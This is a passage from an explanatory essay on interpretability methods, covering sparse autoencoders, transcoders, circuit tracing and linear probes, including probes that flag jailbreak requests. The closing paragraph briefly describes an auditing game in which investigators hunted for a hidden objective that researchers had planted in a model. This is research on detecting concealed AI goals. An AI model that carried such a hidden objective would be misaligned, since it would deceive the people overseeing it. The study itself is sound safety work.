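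The linear probes were nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. Classifiers using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training examples. Classifiers using about 20 features could, but they did clearly worse than the probes on the new requests. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. The features did help the team notice that the harmful and harmless examples were formatted differently, but Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could also detect such flaws in data.

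Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that even a perfect set of features might not help a classifier handle new kinds of request, in which case the experiment would be weak evidence about whether the features are right. This is a fair objection to the results with 1 or 20 features. But Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions of the activations, and these did worse than probes on the original activations. The autoencoder had apparently lost information that mattered for the task. Autoencoders also recovered less of the board than linear probes did in chess and Othello, so this weakness does extend to a language model.

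The DeepMind team reduced its work on improving sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. In a talk that December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a wider move from trying to understand whole models towards methods that researchers can test on practical tasks.

### How much a traced circuit explains

Researchers at Anthropic have used transcoders to trace how a language model arrives at a particular answer. They produce a graph of features that influence one another, with "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. For an 18-layer model and transcoders with 10 million features, Shi and colleagues report that 37% of the influence from input to output passed through features alone when each transcoder covered one layer. The share rose to 61% when features could contribute to several layers. Part of this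 gain may come from shorter paths, which are less likely to pass through an error node.

The 61% figure measures influence within graphs of single answers, and a path can run entirely through features that nobody understands, so the graphs can't be said to explain 61% of the model's behaviour. The graphs also take the attention patterns from the original model, so they don't show why a head attended to one word and not another. Lin and colleagues' attention features address this gap in chess. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that circuit tracing gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of prompts. This is closer to what most people mean by explaining behaviour, but it rests on the researchers' own judgement.

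The share of variation that features reproduce can mislead in the same way. Shi and colleagues describe another Anthropic experiment, in which researchers split a model's activations for a concept into two parts. The first part contained only 6% to 7% of the variation, but swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. An autoencoder could therefore reproduce most of the variation and still miss the part that most affects the model's answers.

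### An unknown list of facts

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders run on language models without difficulty, and some of their features affect the output as expected. But researchers can't mark the features right or wrong as they did in chess, where they had a list of 768 facts to check against. For the report from Port Ansel, they would have to guess which facts belong on the list.

If an autoencoder finds no feature for "acting head of the council", either the model doesn't represent this fact separately or the autoencoder missed it. Smith and colleagues faced the same uncertainty about harmful intent. Their linear probe found a useful direction, but that direction may have combined many smaller concepts, in which case there was no single feature for the autoencoder to find. Similarly, a feature that fits no known description could be a discovery or a by-product of training.

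### Supplying the answers

Researchers can get known answers without a game by planting features in artificial activations, as Chanin did. But they must then assume how a language model arranges its features, which is part of what they want to find out.

Researchers can also give a real language model a task with a known solution. "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary", and researchers know how the answer should change if the names are swapped. Shi and colleagues report that, when researchers tried to control this behaviour in a small language model by editing a few features, autoencoders with fixed random directions did much worse than trained ones. This difference had barely shown up in the general measures.

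Researchers could extend this approach to programs and simulated worlds, because software can list the value of every variable after each line of a program, or the contents of every box after each sentence of a story. But the model may not represent everything on that list. Chess-GPT records nearly the whole board, so a missing piece counts against the autoencoder. Llama and CodeLlama apparently keep no full table of the boxes, so an autoencoder may miss an object simply because the model doesn't record it. Researchers would first have to use probes and interventions to establish which facts the model records, then score the autoencoder on those.

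A third option is to train something into the model and see whether a tool can find it. Marks and colleagues ran an "auditing game" in which investigators looked for an objective that other researchers had given a model. Searching the training data by meaning also worked well, so finding the objective didn't require looking inside the model. A planted objective may be easier to detect than one that develops during ordinary training, because it comes from data written to produce it.
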